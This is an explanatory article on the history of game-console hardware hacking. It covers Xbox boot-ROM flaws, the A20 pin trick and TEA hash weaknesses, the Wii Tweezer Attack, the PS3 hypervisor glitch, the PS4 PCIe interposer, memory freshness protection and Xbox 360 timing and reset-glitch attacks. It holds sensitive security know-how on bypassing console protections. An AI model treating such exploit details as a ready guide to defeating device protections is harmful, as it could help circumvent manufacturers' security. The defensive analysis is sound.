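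Microsoft also changed the southbridge so that the console crashed if the processor read the top 512 bytes while the boot ROM was hidden. This stopped MIST and the byte-by-byte version that Microsoft had not heard of, even though the faulty address comparison remained. But Microsoft did nothing about the wrap-around, so visor's attack still worked on the revised console.

Steil's explanation is that Microsoft rushed, and designed the new ROM before anyone discovered the visor attack. Huang dated his memo 26 May 2002, and its addendum credits visor with a way to bypass the whole security system by changing only the command table. Huang suggested hashing the table or writing all of the start-up commands into the ROM, but admitted that either would need more than 512 bytes. The European Patent Office's *Use of hashing in a secure boot loader* (2003) dates Microsoft's first patent application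 to 7 June 2002, twelve days after the memo. Microsoft may have settled the design by then, but it had a public warning about the table some two months before it began making the consoles.

### One pin from 1984

Within days of obtaining a revised console, the Xbox Linux Project extracted the code from the new boot ROM by grounding one pin on the processor, with no need to tap a bus.

The pin, called A20, exists because of a compatibility problem in early PCs. The first IBM PC's processor could address one megabyte of memory, and addresses beyond that wrapped round to the start. Some programs relied on this. The processor in IBM's 1984 model could address more memory and did not wrap, so IBM added a circuit that forced address line 20 to zero. Processor makers later built this function into their chips, and the Pentium III in the Xbox still had it.

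Line 20 stands for $2^{20}$ bytes, or one megabyte, so with the pin grounded, the Xbox's processor looked for its first instruction one megabyte lower than usual. The secret boot ROM covered only the top 512 bytes of the address range, while the contents of the flash chip repeated throughout the top 16 megabytes. The processor therefore started from flash and never ran the boot ROM. The instruction that made the southbridge hide the ROM never ran either, so a small program in flash could copy the ROM's contents out over a slow internal bus.

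Steil published the method only in 2005, when Microsoft had moved on to the Xbox 360 and could no longer respond. The attack uses nothing particular to the revised boot ROM, so it would presumably have worked on the first Xbox too. It required knowing that a hidden ROM existed and roughly where it was. Huang had worked out both before he built the tap, so he might have been able to use a short piece of wire instead.

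### Why TEA failed as a hash

The Tiny Encryption Algorithm, or TEA, is a cipher whose code is short enough to fit where Microsoft had only a few dozen spare bytes. A designer can turn a cipher into a hash by feeding in the data where the key normally goes. In a common arrangement, called Davies-Meyer, each block of data $m_i$ updates the running hash $H$:

$$H_i = E_{m_i}(H_{i-1}) \oplus H_{i-1}$$

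Here $E_{m_i}$ means encryption with $m_i$ as the key. An attacker who finds two keys that encrypt everything identically can therefore swap one block of data for another without changing the hash. Such keys are easy to construct for TEA.

TEA's key consists of four 32-bit words. Each round of the cipher mixes two of them, $k$ and $k'$, into half of the data, $z$, using the function

$$F = \big((z \ll 4) + k\big) \oplus (z + C) \oplus \big((z \gg 5) + k'\big)$$

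where $C$ is a constant, the arrows shift the bits of $z$ left or right, and the additions discard anything that does not fit into 32 bits. Flipping the top bit of $k$ flips the top bit of the first bracket and nothing else, because any carry falls off the end. Flipping the top bit of $k'$ does the same to the last bracket. The exclusive-or combines the two brackets, and the two flips cancel. The same holds for the other pair of key words, so every key has three others that act exactly like it. Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner published this in 1996, in a paper that Steil's slides reproduce, and they pointed out that it made TEA unsafe in a Davies-Meyer hash.

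On the Xbox, an attacker could therefore flip the top bits of two neighbouring words in the hashed loader and still pass the boot ROM's check. xboxdevwiki's *Exploits* explains how one such change let the attacker's program run. The loader begins with a jump, and the top bit of its first word is part of the jump distance. Flipping that bit moves the destination eight megabytes higher, so it wraps past the top of the address range into main memory, where commands in the unchecked table could already have placed the attacker's program. (Steil gives the two bits as 16 and 31 of a single word, which does not fit the arithmetic.) The Linux developers never needed this attack in their own software, because visor's still worked.

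### Saved games and fonts

Microsoft's system software checked each game's signature before running it, and the Xbox Linux Project found no mistake in that check. But a genuine game read more data after it started, some of which the owner could change. The Xbox's memory cards were nearly standard USB storage, so an owner could edit a saved game on a PC and copy it back. Many games did not check the length of text such as the player's name, so an overlong name overwrote part of the game's working memory. This let an attacker make the processor jump to code hidden in the saved file.

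Games signed their saves, but each game needed the signing key to do so, so the key was on the disc. The Xbox also ran every game in kernel mode, with the same privileges as the system software, probably to gain a little speed. A flaw in one game therefore gave control of the whole machine. According to Steil's slides, his colleague David Jilli looked for such flaws by trying games in alphabetical order. The project used flaws in *007: Agent Under Fire*, *MechAssault* and *Splinter Cell*, among others. An owner could also solder a bridge on the motherboard that the factory used to make the flash chip writable, then use a saved game to install changed system software permanently.

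Microsoft could not remove these flaws, because they were on discs it had signed and sold. The xboxdevwiki page lists one in *Tony Hawk's Pro Skater 4* that a hobbyist described in 2017, and another that Artem Garmash wrote about in 2022.

To avoid loading a game each time, the project attacked the dashboard, the menu program on the Xbox's hard disk. Microsoft had signed the dashboard, which checked the hash of every data file it loaded except two font files. The code that read the fonts had a bug. The project used a saved game to install altered fonts, which didn't require opening the case. From then on, the dashboard crashed at every start and ran the project's code.

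Microsoft fixed the bug in a new dashboard, but hackers copied the old one back. Microsoft then made the system software reject the old dashboard, and hackers found the same bug in the hard disk program that set up Microsoft's online service. After Microsoft blocked that program too, hackers found the bug in an update program on the disc of every game that supported online play. Microsoft couldn't block this program without breaking those games.

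### Seventeen mistakes

In a blog post titled *Xbox Security*, the cryptographer Schneier (2005) summed up Steil's earlier article as "Lots of kindergarten security mistakes." Steil himself thought there had been good reasons for most of the mistakes, which he grouped into 17 kinds.

| Group | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Design | Trading security for money; trading it for speed; overlooking how weaknesses combine; underestimating hackers' resources; building obstacles instead of barriers; using one system against several groups of attackers; relying on secrecy; rushing out fixes |
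| Implementation | Not reading the components' data sheets; not reading the standard books on cryptography; not hiring experienced people; writing checks that miss cases; leaving old code in the product; not testing again with the final parts |
| Policy | Letting the source code leak; letting too few people review it; refusing to talk to hackers |

The project had a working attack using the saved-game flaws in January 2003 and asked Microsoft for a way to run Linux in return for keeping quiet about it. Steil says that Microsoft ignored the request. The project published the attack in July, after disguising the code to hinder its use for copied games. Microsoft later became more willing to talk. In *Bluehat07 @ Microsoft*, Huang, writing as bunnie, found the company "very receptive" to fixing an Xbox 360 flaw before its discoverers published it.

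Steil argues that designers should build barriers, which make an attack impossible, and not bother with obstacles, which only make it harder. One obstacle on the Xbox was a hard disk password that differed from console to console. Hackers got past it by unplugging the disk from a running Xbox and connecting it to a running PC. The check on MIST's forbidden address did more harm than good, since it showed attackers where to look. The change that made the console crash, by contrast, blocked even an attack that Microsoft did not know about.

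But his own history contains evidence that obstacles delay people. The visor and MIST mistakes were in every console from the first day, yet nobody is known to have found them until Huang had read the hidden code. People then found them within days. Hiding the code delayed attackers for some time, and changing the key and the chip delayed them by about two more weeks. That was a small benefit for a console that Microsoft sold for about four years.

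The Xbox One is a harder case for Steil. Schneier's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* describes a successful attack on its boot ROM more than a decade after its release. By Steil's definition, the console's protections were obstacles because somebody got past them, but they held for longer than most consoles stay on sale.

Steil also judges success by whether anyone breaks in, while a manufacturer may care more about how many owners go on to modify their consoles. A reader on Schneier's blog asked whether Microsoft had ever meant to make copying impossible, and suspected that Steil was attacking a straw man. Huang makes a similar point in his slides, that an economic or legal barrier can be enough of a deterrent. Soldering 31 wires would deter many ordinary owners, pressing spring-loaded pins onto a chip would deter fewer, and copying a file from a USB stick would deter hardly any. Steil gives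 no figures for how many owners modified their consoles, so we can't tell from his account how much these differences affected sales. His account does show that attackers removed the obstacles for everyone else within about two years.

### What a signature would have stopped

If the boot ROM had checked a signature, as Huang recommended, nobody could have used a key read from the bus to approve a changed loader. But hackers' attacks on the two versions of the console show how many other weaknesses would have remained.

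| Attack | Needed Microsoft's secret key? | Needed the hidden boot code first? | Worked on the revised Xbox? | Would a signature check in the boot ROM have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed, re-encrypted loader | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Visor (wrap-around) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| MIST (alias address) | No | Yes | No | No |
| A20 pin | No | No | Yes | No |
| TEA bit flips | No | Yes, the revised code | Only there | Yes |
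| Saved games and fonts | No | No, but it helped | Yes | No |

The visor attack would have survived a signature check because it depends on the check failing. A loader with a bad signature would have sent the processor to the same faulty halting code as a loader with a bad check value. MIST takes effect while the interpreter is running, before the loader has been decrypted or checked, and the A20 pin attack skips the boot ROM entirely. To stop these three attacks, Microsoft would have had to verify the command table, test the halting code on the Intel processor and deal with the old pin. The saved-game and font attacks work after every signature has passed. Their entry reads "helped" because the broken boot process let Steil's group run modified system software to study how games behaved.

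A signature check would also have depended on the boot ROM's instructions reaching the processor unaltered. They travelled over the same exposed bus that Huang had tapped, and Huang's slides describe replacing one in transit with a few precisely timed pulses.

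## What can an owner do by altering bus signals, and can encryption stop it?

A manufacturer can defeat a tap like Huang's by keeping its secrets inside one chip. An attacker can still succeed by altering the signals on a bus, because this works even if no secret travels over it. The chip runs its code correctly but acts on false data, or its requests go to the wrong place, or its writes never reach memory. The attacker can then reach memory that the chip's rules put off limits, or keep access that the chip was supposed to withdraw.

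But an attacker who alters signals has to make the right change at the right moment, whereas Huang, who only tapped the bus, could record first and sort the data afterwards. The people who attacked Nintendo's Wii and Sony's PlayStation 3 and PlayStation 4 each found a way to make the timing matter less.

### The Wii's wandering window

The Wii, which Nintendo released in 2006, has two processors. The faster one runs games, while a small security processor inside the graphics chip decrypts software, checks signatures and controls which memory the faster one can use. The security processor's operating system is called IOS (unrelated to Apple's iOS). In *Console Hacking 2008*, marcan and bushing (2008) called the design "pretty secure" and added "Theoretically." They belonged to Team Twiizers, a group that wanted to run its own programs on the console.

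The group got in through the Wii's support for games made for its predecessor, the GameCube. Nintendo didn't require signatures on GameCube software, so the Wii runs it in a restricted mode. In this mode, a hardware register lets the faster processor use only the first 16 megabytes of a 64-megabyte memory chip outside the processors. However, the Wii always starts in its normal mode and then restarts into GameCube mode. Nintendo's software did not clear the other 48 megabytes in between, so they still held whatever IOS had left there.

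An address in a 64-megabyte memory has 26 bits. The lower 24 choose a byte within a 16-megabyte window, and the upper two choose one of four windows:

$$2^{26} = 2^{2} \times 2^{24}$$

The register checked each address before it left the chip. Team Twiizers bridged address lines on the circuit board, which changed the window after the check. When a program requested a byte in the first window, the register allowed the request, but the memory chip returned the byte at the same position in another window. (Memory chips receive an address in parts over shared wires, so the real lines correspond to windows less neatly than this.) The group called this method the Tweezer Attack. It didn't need precise timing because the lines could stay bridged while the program copied the data. According to WiiBrew's *Tweezer Attack*, a page by Wii hobbyists, the program sent the data to a computer through a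 GameCube controller port.

The copy contained the console's keys, unencrypted. Nintendo had stored most of them in one-time-programmable memory inside the graphics chip, where they were hard to extract, but IOS kept copies in the outside memory. Some of the keys were unique to each Wii, while others, including the "common key" that protects the keys to individual games, were the same in every console.

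The copy also contained much of the code of IOS, in which the group found a serious mistake in the signature check. To compare the hash in an RSA signature with the hash of the software, IOS used a function meant for text, which stops at the first zero byte because a zero marks the end of a piece of text. An attacker could supply a signature consisting entirely of zeros, since

$$0^{e} \bmod n = 0$$

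for any public values $e$ and $n$. The hash from the signature was then all zeros too, and it matched any software whose real hash began with a zero byte. One hash in 256 does, so the attacker changed a few unimportant bytes and tried again until one came up, after about 256 attempts on average. The group never learned Nintendo's signing key and no longer needed it.

Other owners could run their own programs without bridging anything, by loading a saved game the group had made. The Wii signs saved games with a key from inside the console, and once the group had extracted such a key, it could sign its own. Its saved game for *The Legend of Zelda: Twilight Princess* overran the game's memory and started a program from a memory card. The group first showed unsigned code running in December 2007, and by its account Nintendo took until October 2008 to correct the signature check almost everywhere.

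Nintendo later tried to stop the bridging as well, though WiiBrew says Nintendo's reason is unclear. A hacker known as tmbinc had suggested bridging the lines so that they always selected the first window. Nintendo seems to have responded by having its software write random data to memory and verify it. WiiBrew points out that this detects bridging only if the console fills all four windows before checking any, because the later writes then overwrite the earlier ones. If the console writes and checks one window at a time, each check reads back the data just written to the first window and passes.

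### The PlayStation 3 mapping that stayed

Sony originally let owners install Linux on the PlayStation 3. Linux ran under a hypervisor, which blocked its access to parts of the machine such as the graphics chip (Lawson 2010, *How the Playstation 3 Hypervisor Was Hacked*). In September 2009 Sony left the Linux option out of a new, slimmer model. According to Steil's *Playstation 3 Hacking*, this is why George Hotz, already known for his work on the iPhone, attacked the hypervisor. Hotz told The Register (2010) that he had used hardware "to open a small hole" and software to widen it to the whole system.

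The hole was in a page table. A processor uses page tables to translate the addresses in a program into locations in physical memory, and a program can reach only the locations that its table lists. Each entry in the table is called a mapping. On the PlayStation 3 the tables were in memory outside the processor, and only the hypervisor was supposed to change them. Lawson worked out the sequence from the code that Hotz published, and *Hacking embedded systems* (2010) summarises it:

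1. Linux obtained a block of memory and filled part of a page table with duplicate mappings to it. All of this was allowed.
2. Linux gave the block back, and the hypervisor began erasing the mappings one after another.
3. Hotz sent an electrical pulse to the memory bus, and a write that should have erased a mapping had no effect.
4. The hypervisor treated the block as free, but Linux could still read and change it.
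5. Linux asked for new memory spaces, each with its own page table, until the hypervisor placed one of the tables in that block.
6. Linux wrote its own mappings into the table and gave itself access to all of the console's memory, including the hypervisor's.

The duplicate mappings kept the hypervisor writing the same kind of data for much longer, and only one of those writes had to fail, so the pulse didn't need the very accurate timing required to hit one particular write. In instructions reprinted in Darknet's *Playstation 3 (PS3) Finally Hacked & Exploit Released* (2010), Hotz still told users to expect repeated attempts and crashes.

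BGR's *Mr. "Make it blackra1n" geohot successfully hacks PS3* reports that Hotz claimed "read/write access to the entire system memory" on his blog. He could now copy out the hypervisor and study it, but he could not yet run copied games. Threatpost's *Inside the PlayStation 3 Exploit* describes control of the hypervisor as a necessary first step towards attacks on games or the disc drive.

Sony could not change the memory bus in consoles it had sold, so in April 2010 it released an update that removed their Linux option, which Hotz had started from. Steil notes that owners who refused the update lost the console's online features.

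The weakness in the hardware remained. PS3 Developer wiki's *Vulnerabilities* credits a hobbyist with reviving the attack in 2025 on the last model of the console, running a recent version of Sony's software, and lists the flaw as unpatchable. ModChat (2025), a podcast about console modification, reported in May that the revived attack had led to a separate and better one. Time Extension's *History In The Making* (2026) describes the newer method, in which a Raspberry Pi Pico, a cheap hobbyist microcontroller, injects data into the console's memory. More than fifteen years after Hotz's pulse, owners can use this method to run modified system software that Sony's updates cannot remove.

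### The PlayStation 4's slow impostor

The PlayStation 4 has a standard type of PC processor and runs a modified version of FreeBSD, a free operating system. Much of the code is public, but Sony's version isn't, and a program is hard to attack without a copy. Members of a group called fail0verflow met to get one. In *Console Hacking 2016*, a talk at a hacker conference, marcan (2016) explains how they chose which wires to attack.

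The drives, the wireless chip and most other devices could only answer the processor's commands, so a fake device in their place could do little without a bug in the processor's software. The memory bus gave access to everything but was very fast. marcan warned designers not to rely on that speed, but the group saw an easier target in the link between the main chip and the southbridge, which uses PCI Express, the standard that connects graphics cards to PCs. A device on this link can read and write main memory without waiting for the processor to ask (direct memory access). PCI Express also works over poor wiring and allows long delays before a reply.

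The group cut the link. It connected the southbridge to a PC motherboard, where it behaved like an expansion card, and connected the console's main chip to an FPGA that imitated the southbridge. Messages passed between the two halves over a serial cable at 115,200 bits a second. A serial cable uses about ten bits for each character, and the group spelled out each byte as two characters:

$$\frac{115{,}200}{10 \times 2} = 5{,}760 \text{ bytes a second}$$

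Huang's recorder had to keep up with a bus about 70,000 times as fast, but the PlayStation 4 waited for the replies. The group later used a network connection to speed up one direction.

To guard against a misbehaving device, Sony's main chip contains an IOMMU, a unit that lets each device reach only the memory that the processor has opened to it. To read from flash memory, Sony's software opened a small buffer to the southbridge and closed it when the data had arrived. But the IOMMU opens memory in whole pages, which are 64 kilobytes long on the PlayStation 4, so opening the page for a 512-byte buffer, for example, exposes 128 times as much memory as the device needs. Sony had also put the buffer on the stack, where the operating system's core keeps its working data and the addresses of the code to run next.

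The device at the other end was an FPGA that could rewrite almost the whole stack, but the processor's software treated it as Sony's southbridge writing into one buffer. The group used this to run its own code, then copied the core of the operating system, the browser engine and the system libraries. fail0verflow's *Console Hacking 2016: Postscript* (2016) dates the first copies to two years before the talk. marcan described the modified console as "a giant mess of wires", and the group did not expect other owners to build one. It wanted the code to look for software bugs, which anyone could then use without modifying the hardware.

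### Encryption, integrity and freshness

Manufacturers can protect data on a bus in three ways. Encryption stops someone who sees the data from reading it. Integrity protection ensures that any change to the data is detected. Freshness protection stops anyone from replacing new data with an older copy. None of these protections provides the other two.

Suppose a chip stores a permission in external memory as a single byte, which is 01 if a program may use a certain page of memory and 00 if it may not.

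Without encryption, the chip can store a byte along with a tag, a short value that it computes from the data and a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce a valid tag for changed data, and the chip also rejects old data. An attacker who taps the bus can still read the byte. That may be harmless if the byte holds a permission, but if it belongs to a key, the attacker has learned part of the key. A tag on the Xbox's boot key would not have stopped Huang from recording it.

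**Without integrity.** The chip encrypts the byte with a stream cipher, as Microsoft did the Xbox's loader, but uses a new key stream for every write, so that an old value put back in memory would decrypt to nonsense. The permission is 00 and the current byte of key stream is 5C, so the memory holds 5C. An attacker who guesses that the permission is 00 changes 5C to 5D. The chip decrypts this to

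$$5D \oplus 5C = 01$$

and grants access. A cipher that scrambles a whole block at once would deny the attacker this exact control, but the altered block would still decrypt to something. If the software treats any value other than 00 as permission, a random byte works 255 times out of 256.

**Without freshness.** The chip now encrypts the byte and adds a tag that covers both the address and the data. The values below are invented, and a real tag would be much longer.

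| Moment | Permission | Encrypted byte in memory | Tag in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip grants access | 01 | A7 | 3E |
| Chip withdraws access | 00 | 52 | 91 |
| Attacker puts the old pair back | 01 | A7 | 3E |

The attacker cannot read the byte or make a new tag, but putting back the old pair restores access. The tag is valid because the chip made that pair itself.

To get freshness, a chip can count its writes to each address and include the count $n$ in the tag:

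$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_K(a, n, d)$$

Here $\mathrm{MAC}_K$ is the function that makes tags with the secret key $K$, $a$ is the address and $d$ is the encrypted data. After the second write the count is 2, so the old tag, made with a count of 1, no longer matches. The count has to be stored where the attacker can't restore an old one. An 8-gigabyte memory divided into 64-byte blocks has $2^{27}$ blocks, about 134 million. A four-byte count for each block takes 512 megabytes, far more than fits inside a processor.

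Designers can instead arrange the counts or tags in a tree, where each value is used to check several below it, and keep only the top value inside the chip. If each value covers eight others, the tree for this memory has nine levels, because $8^9 = 2^{27}$. The chip may have to check several extra values on each memory read, although it can cache recently used ones. Ensuring freshness between two processors takes much less work, since each can count the messages and reject any that arrive out of order. A memory chip can't do this because it only stores what it receives.

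### What each protection would have done

Encrypting the Wii's memory with a single key would not have stopped Team Twiizers, because they read the memory through the console's own processor, which would have decrypted whatever it fetched. Encryption that also depended on the address would have stopped them, because a byte written in the fourth window but fetched as part of the first would have decrypted to nonsense. An authentication tag that covered the address would have detected the switch. Clearing the memory before entering GameCube mode would have been simpler than either.

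Hotz's pulse worked because nothing checked that the data in memory was fresh. It stopped a write, which left the old data in place as if an attacker had restored it. Encrypting the page table and tagging every entry would not have prevented this, because the surviving entry would still have decrypted correctly and carried a valid tag. Integrity checks would have caught a pulse that garbled the entry, but not one that merely stopped the write. The hypervisor could have read each entry back from memory after erasing it. This would have taken little extra work and at least forced the attacker to disturb the read too.

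Microsoft gave the Xbox 360 encrypted memory years before Hotz's attack. Designers were still most likely to leave out freshness, the guarantee that a read returns the latest data written. Researchers have since attacked servers' encrypted memory by redirecting addresses and replaying old data.

Sony could have kept the FPGA from replacing the PlayStation 4's southbridge by making the southbridge prove its identity and by encrypting the link. But the southbridge is a computer with its own memory and operating system, and an attacker who took control of it would have passed the identity check. The software therefore also had to give each buffer its own page, so that the device could reach only the memory it needed. Harrison and colleagues, whose survey of circuit-board attacks doesn't cover the PlayStation 4, recommend another layer of protection. They attribute direct memory access attacks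 to processors that leave sensitive data in main memory unencrypted and unchecked, since an IOMMU cannot help if the attacker reaches the memory without going through it.

### Fifty attacks on circuit boards

The survey, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, responds to researchers who had proposed sensors and imaging methods to detect tampering with circuit boards, often citing game-console modchips as a reason for needing them. Harrison and colleagues suspected that ordinary cryptography, properly applied, would have stopped most of the attacks. They reviewed more than fifty, both real and proposed, and sorted them into five classes by the mistake that made each one possible, plus a sixth for attacks that even properly applied cryptography could not prevent.

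| What the designers failed to do | An attack from the survey |
|---|---|
| Check stored code or data | Replacing the software of a voting machine with a chess program |
| Encrypt secrets that leave a chip | Reading a laptop's disk encryption keys from the bus of its security chip |
| Authenticate another component | Resetting a security chip separately from the processor and feeding it false reports |
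| Check data arriving at a chip | Changing a harmless message on its way to a security chip into a forbidden one |
| Restrict untrusted devices | Plugging a tiny computer into a router's maintenance port, which asked for no password |
| Nothing; design cannot help | Adding parts to a fan's control circuit so that the fan switches off |

They concluded that sound design and careful implementation would have prevented most of the attacks. A chip that checks cryptographic tags rejects changed data however the attacker altered the board, while a sensor has to detect the particular probe or added chip, which may be very small or buried between layers. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend protecting a board's digital connections with cryptography first and using sensors for what remains.

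Their list has no class for missing freshness checks, which confirm that data is current. They describe an attacker replaying old fingerprints to a phone's processor, and another leaving stale reports in a security chip, but classify these as missing encryption, integrity or authentication. They also say that signatures can protect working memory, but a signature check detects changed data, not old data with a valid signature. A designer who worked through all five classes could still build a console vulnerable to Hotz's attack.

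The survey's main finding is also weaker evidence for good design than it first appears. Most of the attacks hit systems with no serious protection against someone with access to the board. Apart from voltage glitching of small embedded chips, the original Xbox and the Xbox 360 were the only systems in the survey whose designers had tried to build such protection and failed. The voting machines and routers show that boards fail without a defence, which leaves only a few products as evidence that a good defence holds. Harrison and colleagues relied on the last Xbox 360 models and the Xbox One, and knew of no successful tampering with either. In 2026 a researcher glitched the Xbox One's boot ROM, though only on the 2013 models, according to The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*.

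A push-button, power supply or reset line cannot compute a cryptographic tag, so a chip must act on whatever voltage arrives. Harrison and colleagues accept this for analogue controls, but they count a glitch that defeats a boot check as an error by the people who wrote the check. They have reasons for this, since a programmer can repeat an important comparison after random delays, which makes a glitch hard to aim, and a chip designer can filter the power and reset lines. But these measures only make a successful glitch less likely, whereas a good tag is practically impossible to forge. Counting every successful glitch as a programmer's mistake makes it easier to conclude that good design would have prevented the attack.

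The survey also assumes that attackers stay outside the chips. It describes a sound design as one that forces attackers to target the silicon instead of the board, and Harrison and colleagues accept that a government could afford to do that. Encryption, integrity and freshness all depend on a secret key inside the processor. An attacker who reads that key from the silicon can decrypt that machine's memory and forge its integrity tags.

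## What happened when the boot code moved inside the processor?

Microsoft released the Xbox 360 in November 2005, this time with the boot ROM inside the main processor. The first instructions no longer crossed any wire on the circuit board, so a tap like Huang's could not record them. Steil and Felix Domke, the hacker known as tmbinc, lectured on the design in 2007. The announcement of one lecture, which the fan site 360-HQ printed, referred to "the disaster of the original Xbox" and called its successor's protection "probably the most sophisticated consumer hardware security system to date". But hackers had already got past it. At a hacker conference that December, Steil and Domke (2007) explained in *Why Silicon-Based Security is still that hard* how they had done so and how Linux came to run on the console.

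### What Microsoft put on the chip

For the Xbox 360, Microsoft had IBM build a custom processor instead of buying a standard one. *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 1*, published on icode4.coffee by a hobbyist who works as a security engineer, lists a 32-kilobyte boot ROM among the chip's components. This ROM is 64 times the size of the one Huang read, which left room for the signature check he had recommended. It decrypts the first loader from flash memory and verifies Microsoft's 2,048-bit RSA signature on it.

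The chip also has 768 fuses, tiny links that the console can burn but never restore. Some store a per-device key, and others record which updates the console has installed. A unit called the security engine encrypts main memory with keys that the console picks at random each time it starts.

| Kind of memory | Encrypted? | Checked on every read? | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Yes | Yes | The hypervisor, its page tables and its keys |
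| Encrypted | Yes | No | The code of games and the operating system |
| Ordinary | No | No | Data that the graphics chip and other devices have to read |

In protected memory, the processor computes a 16-bit checksum for every 128-byte block and stores it inside the chip. This protects the hypervisor against both altered and outdated data. If someone restores an old block, or stops a new one from being written as Hotz did on the PlayStation 3, the block doesn't match its checksum and the processor halts. The encryption also depends on the memory address, so the wire-bridging attack that opened the Wii would have produced only unreadable data.

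The checksums share 64 kilobytes of memory on the chip. At two bytes each, there is room for 32,768 of them, and together they cover

$$32{,}768 \times 128 \text{ bytes} = 4 \text{ MB}$$

out of the console's 512. Microsoft therefore protected the hypervisor fully and left the code of games and the operating system encrypted but unchecked. Nobody is known to have exploited that gap until 2025.

The hypervisor is only 256 kilobytes long. Games and the operating system run with fewer privileges and must go through it to load any new program, and it verifies Microsoft's signature first. It also never makes the same piece of memory both writable and executable. A doctored saved game gave an attacker control of the whole machine on the first Xbox, but on the 360 it gave control of only one game, which still could not load an unsigned program.

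None of this stopped people from copying games. A copied game still carries Microsoft's valid signature, and the DVD drive was a separate device outside the processor. In 2006 hackers changed the drive's software so that it reported copied discs as genuine.

### Half of a number

An update in October 2006 introduced the hypervisor's only known mistake for almost twenty years. Programs request services from the hypervisor by number. The hypervisor checks that the number is in range, then uses it to look up the right code in a table. In the faulty version, the check looked at only the lower 32 bits of a 64-bit number, while the lookup used all 64.

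There were 97 services, and an attacker could ask for number

$$n = 2^{61} + 63$$

The lower 32 bits of this are 63, so it passed the check. Each table entry is four bytes long, so the hypervisor multiplied the number by four to find the entry:

$$4n = 2^{63} + 252$$

On the 360's processor, setting the top bit of an address, worth $2^{63}$, bypasses the protected memory. With that bit set, the hypervisor read the table entry as ordinary, unencrypted data, which the attacker had put there, and jumped to wherever it pointed. Hackers put the data in place by altering the shaders in the game *King Kong*. Shaders are small programs that run on the graphics chip, which could write to main memory, and Microsoft's signature did not cover them.

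Earlier versions discarded the upper half of the product, so the short check was harmless. The icode4.coffee write-up suggests that the change was probably not a deliberate edit by Microsoft but the result of an update to the compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions. Similar unexplained changes elsewhere in the hypervisor support this explanation but don't prove it.

forahobby (2007), in *Xbox360 Hypervisor Vulnerability*, reposted the anonymous discoverer's advisory and its timeline. The discoverer had unsigned code running 16 days after the faulty update came out. He first tried to contact Microsoft on 15 December, reached the company on 3 January and saw it release a repair six days later.

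### Sixteen bytes, one at a time

Microsoft's repair worked only if owners could not reinstall the faulty version, which still had a valid signature. Reinstalling old software is a replay attack, like restoring old data in memory, and the Xbox 360 used its fuses to prevent it. Updates burned fuses, and the console started a version of the system only if a counter stored with it in flash matched the number of burned fuses.

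An owner could edit that counter, but the console also checked a 16-byte keyed hash that covered it. Computing a new hash required the per-device key in the fuses, and guessing all 16 bytes at once would have required searching $2^{128}$ possibilities.

A hacker known as arnezami noticed that the boot code compared the hash in flash byte by byte with the one it had just computed, and stopped at the first difference. The time the comparison took was therefore a side channel. The invented example below uses a three-byte hash, 4C 91 07.

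| Guess | Bytes compared before the console stops |
|---|---|
| 00 00 00 | 1 |
| 4C 00 00 | 2 |
| 4C 91 00 | 3 |
| 4C 91 07 | 3, and the console starts |

The attacker tries every value of the first byte until one takes longer, keeps it and moves on to the second. For the real hash, this takes at most

$$16 \times 256 = 4{,}096$$

guesses and about half as many on average, according to Free60's *Timing Attack* (2007), a page by the hobbyists who brought free software to the 360. It puts the difference between a right and a wrong byte at about 2,200 microseconds, which a cheap microcontroller can measure. Each guess took about two seconds, because the equipment had to rewrite part of the flash memory each time. At that rate 2,048 guesses take 68 minutes, which matches the hour and ten minutes that users typically reported. Searching for the whole hash at the same speed would take about $10^{31}$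 years.

The console computed the right answer with its own key, and its response time revealed that answer to the attacker, who never learned the key during this process.

Hackaday's *Timing Attack XBox 360 Kernel Downgrade* (2007) reported the full release of the method that September. At that point it could take any 360 back to older software, but it did nothing more by itself. To run a program of their own, the owner then had to install the faulty version from October 2006 and start the altered *King Kong* disc. That program could read the console's key from the fuses. With the key, arnezami explained, an owner could choose which of Microsoft's versions to run but not change any of them.

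Microsoft gave new consoles boot code whose comparison does not stop early. Domke pointed out that Microsoft could also burn a fuse in older consoles to make them refuse the old boot code, though the big update of autumn 2007 did not do this. Some owners considered disconnecting the part of the circuit board needed for burning fuses. Domke warned them that an update could check whether the fuse had burned, and a console that failed the check might not start again.

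### The factory mode

In 2009 hackers found a way to exploit the 2006 flaw in under five seconds, without the game. They had to write data to particular places in main memory while the operating system was running. Free60's *The JTAG / SMC Hack* describes how they used two parts of the console together, since neither could do this alone.

The system management controller, a small microcontroller in the southbridge that handles power, fans and the clock, ran unsigned software, so an owner could change it. It could start a copy from flash memory into main memory, but it could not choose where the data went. The graphics chip's debug port could set the destination, but the boot code disabled the port before the operating system loaded. The hackers therefore set the destination through the port early in start-up and had the management controller start the copy later, when the operating system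 first requested the time from it.

The hackers also had to make an updated console load the faulty version, and for this they used a mode left over from the production line. If the data tying the software to a particular console was all zeros, the boot code treated the console as unfinished and skipped the check. At first this did not help attackers, because a console in factory mode ignored updates and ran only the system from 2005, which did not contain the flaw. Then Microsoft changed the boot code to apply updates in factory mode too, and the hackers could load any version they wanted.

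Microsoft had started to encrypt the next loader with the per-device key, which should have stopped the attackers from preparing their own. They recovered the first such loader from a console on which the timing attack still worked. For the next version, they worked out what Microsoft had probably changed, edited their copy and compared its hash with the one stored in the readable part of the boot code. The hashes matched, which showed that they had rebuilt Microsoft's file exactly. Encryption does little to hide a file that differs only slightly from a known one if the attacker can check each guess.

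Microsoft's update of summer 2009 closed this route. Later boot code recognised the two faulty versions by their hashes and refused to start them.

### A reset too short to reset

Once the hypervisor was repaired, hackers had no software flaw left to exploit. In 2011 GliGli, working with another hacker, Tiros, published an attack on the processor itself. GliGli's account, Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, credits Domke with observing that the 360's designers had not prepared it for this kind of attack.

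A signal on a processor's reset pin normally restarts the whole chip. GliGli found that a very short pulse on the 360's reset pin instead makes the processor execute an instruction wrongly. If the pulse arrives while a loader is comparing the next loader's hash with the expected value, the check can pass even when they differ. The console then runs whatever the attacker has put in flash.

The pulse has to arrive at the right moment, which is difficult when the processor is running at full speed and executing billions of instructions a second. The hackers therefore slowed it down first. On the older consoles, a test signal on the circuit board cut the processor's speed by a factor of 128. They could tell when the comparison began because the console put out a progress code on a set of diagnostic pins at each stage of its start-up.

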